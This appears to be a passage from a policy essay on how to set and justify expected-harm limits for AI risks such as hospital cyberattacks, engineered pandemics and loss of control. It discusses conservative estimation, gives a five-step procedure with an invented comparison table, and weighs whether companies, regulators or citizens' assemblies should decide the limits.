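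The EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in gasoline could have gone wrong in this way. Critics warned that less lead would mean more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times as much as the public. For lead, it counted deaths from heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered them. Lead still appeared far more harmful, with possibly 5,000 preventable deaths a year against fewer than four cancer cases from benzene at service stations. Further analysis suggested that reducing lead would probably reduce benzene too. If the estimates had been closer, the uneven caution might have blocked a rule that saved thousands of lives.

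The same could happen with AI, because analysts can check cyber estimates against past attacks but have no such record for loss of control. If they choose a high figure whenever they are unsure, they will exaggerate the risk of loss of control more than the risk of cyberattacks. A developer might then spend money on preventing loss of control that would have saved more lives if spent on protecting hospital networks.

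### The defense of high estimates

Finkel concedes that caution is uneven, but argues that an estimate can look extreme and still be reasonable. Suppose a risk is the product of three quantities, each with about a 95% chance of lying within a factor of 100 of its middle value. A few very high possible values then raise the average risk to about four times its 95th percentile. An estimate at that percentile would be too low for the equal-harm rule, which uses the average. But multiplying the 95th percentiles of the three quantities would give an estimate about 30 times the average.

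If the factors are even more uncertain, multiplying their 95th percentiles can give a figure below the average, as Finkel (1994) explains in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. A high percentile may therefore look cautious but is a poor substitute for the average, which Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend calculating. Hugh Conway, an official at the US workplace safety agency OSHA, objected in *Risk Assessment at OSHA* (1987) that their method could raise estimates. They replied that they wanted accurate estimates, not low ones, but admitted that assigning a probability to every assumption was a long-term goal.

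Finkel's other main argument is that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. A traveler would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, and Finkel thinks the public would similarly rather waste some money than lose lives. Using the 95th percentile implies that an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

It is reasonable to want more caution about some risks, but that preference should be reflected in how strict the limit is, not in the risk estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to a school that cares most about helping poor students, which should give those students' progress more weight rather than exaggerate how well a reading program works for them. They also warn that officials who know the estimates are inflated may informally discount them.

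Finkel adds that cautious assumptions may make up for dangers that assessors left out. Such omissions are a serious concern for loss of control, since nobody can list every way it might happen. But a developer can include a separate allowance for unlisted dangers, which others can compare with the allowances in other domains.

### A procedure for combining reasons

A developer can avoid most of these mistakes by taking five steps:

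1. Estimate the harm using averages, without added caution.
2. List every proposed adjustment to the limit and the fact it rests on.
3. Drop adjustments that the estimate already covers, add omitted harms to the estimate, and merge adjustments that rest on the same fact.
4. State how strict each limit is compared with the others.
5. Publish all of this before testing the model.

The table applies these steps to three invented cases, starting from a limit of 10 expected deaths a year or the equivalent. Each domain contains only one possible event.

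| | Cyberattack on hospitals | Engineered pandemic | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | 100 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Omitted harm added to the estimate | Disruption, equal to 100 deaths | Slow recovery, 1 million deaths | Lost freedom, equal to 30 million deaths |
| Adjustments dropped | Twice as loose because patches are available | Twice as strict because hospitals would be overwhelmed | Ten times as strict for permanence, and again for severity |
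| Margin for thin evidence | None | 2 | 3, reduced from 10 |
| Final limit (deaths or equivalent per year) | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Highest acceptable probability per year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 12 million |

The estimates of immediate deaths already account for software companies issuing patches and hospitals filling up, so the developer drops the separate adjustments for these. For loss of control, the developer replaces the margins for permanence and severity with an estimate of the harm permanence would cause.

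Loss of control gets a larger margin for thin evidence than the pandemic does, because testers can at least measure parts of a biological attack. But the evidence isn't bad enough to justify a margin of ten for loss of control and two for the pandemic. The final limit for loss of control is three times as strict as the one for cyberattack. Under the original proposals, which set a limit of 20 for cyberattack and 0.01 for loss of control, it would have been 2,000 times as strict.

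The procedure requires judgment. For example, giving no weight to lost freedom would raise the acceptable probability of losing control from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million. A developer could also loosen a limit by claiming that two separate reasons are the same. Publishing the list lets others dispute these choices, but someone still has to make the final decision.

### Who should set the limits

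Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argue in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that limits chosen by an industry will generally not serve society as a whole. Their example is Norway, where petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own limits for major accidents. British authorities set such limits themselves. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a 2024 report for the Norwegian regulator Havtil, compares four approaches, one of which would extend the regulatory requirements.

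A company's interests can differ from society's even if it estimates the risk honestly. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $500 million, bring no other benefits, and cause 40 expected deaths. At $20 million per death, the harm is $800 million, so society would be better off without the release. But if the company expects to pay only a quarter of that, or $200 million, it gains by releasing the model.

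Koessler and colleagues apply the argument to AI, saying they think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on risks to the public, and that companies should set these limits only if regulators don't. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged users and other affected people most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and public bodies most responsible for addressing them. But a company's responsibility for reducing a risk doesn't give it the right to decide how much of that risk other people must accept.

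Companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them. But Koessler and colleagues note that governments may know more about attackers and society's weak points, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Regulators also need a lot of expertise to check a company's estimates, and they may have to make their own.

Law is also slow to change. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that it might have Critical cyber ability, and few legislatures could write a new capability threshold in that time. A limit on expected harm would last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. A legislature could set that limit and the ratios between domains, and leave companies to work out the matching capability thresholds under a regulator's supervision. A company could still adopt a stricter limit whenever new evidence justified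 one.

Governments can have a conflict of interest too. A country with 4% of the world's population might receive most of an AI company's profits, while deaths from a pandemic would be spread evenly across the world. If its government allowed 10 expected deaths a year among its own citizens, it would be accepting 250 worldwide. National authorities therefore have a better claim than companies to decide for their own citizens, but not for everyone else.

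California's SB 53 and the EU code still leave developers to choose how much risk is acceptable, but many experts want a broader group to decide. Schuett, Choi and colleagues questioned 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that conflicts of interest could distort the process, but they didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and institutions that can keep risk models up to date, which would help whoever sets the limits.

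### Asking the public

Citizens' assemblies bring ordinary people together to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that they are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear in pursuit of its goals. Their slowness is an advantage for this task but would be a problem in an emergency.

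Recent public deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with other questions. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, and the organizers compared their views with those of control groups. In November, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A one-day event with 99 participants in Edinburgh in spring 2026 led to recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

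These events show that organizers can get people to discuss AI policy in depth, but we can't learn much from them about how citizens would choose between limits of 10 and 3.3 expected deaths. An assembly on that question could recommend how many deaths to treat as equal to a permanent loss of freedom, or how much margin to add when evidence is thin. A few dozen people can't bind a whole country, so an elected legislature would still have to adopt their recommendation or explain why it chose differently.
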